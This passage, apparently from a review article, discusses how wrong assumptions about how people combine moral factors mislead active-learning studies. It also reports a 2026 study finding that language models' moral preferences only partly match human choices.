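Assuming the wrong rule of combination can also make a researcher's choice of questions less effective. To save time, many studies use active learning, in which a program picks each new comparison based on the answers so far. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who followed a small decision tree, while the program modelled their choices with a weighted sum. Even the weighted sum closest to the tree made many errors, and active learning was often no better than choosing questions at random.

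They also simulated people whose moral views changed during the questioning, since research suggests that people's first few answers to moral dilemmas can be inconsistent. The better of their two active learning methods recovered quickly when the cases had only a few features. When the cases had many features and the views changed drastically, both methods did no better than asking questions at random, and sometimes did worse, because they still relied on the earlier answers. An observer who pools answers from before and after such a change may find that no single total fits them, and wrongly conclude that the person had two criteria all along.

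*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) found that the moral preferences of ten language models also depart from a simple sum, and that these departures are partly shared across models. To test whether people agreed with the models, the study had 25 participants choose between profiles in ten pairs where all the models preferred the same profile. Participants chose that profile 91% of the time in five of the pairs, but only 62% of the time in the other five. So a language model may be a fair guide to how people combine some moral considerations but a poor guide to how they combine others, even when all the models agree.
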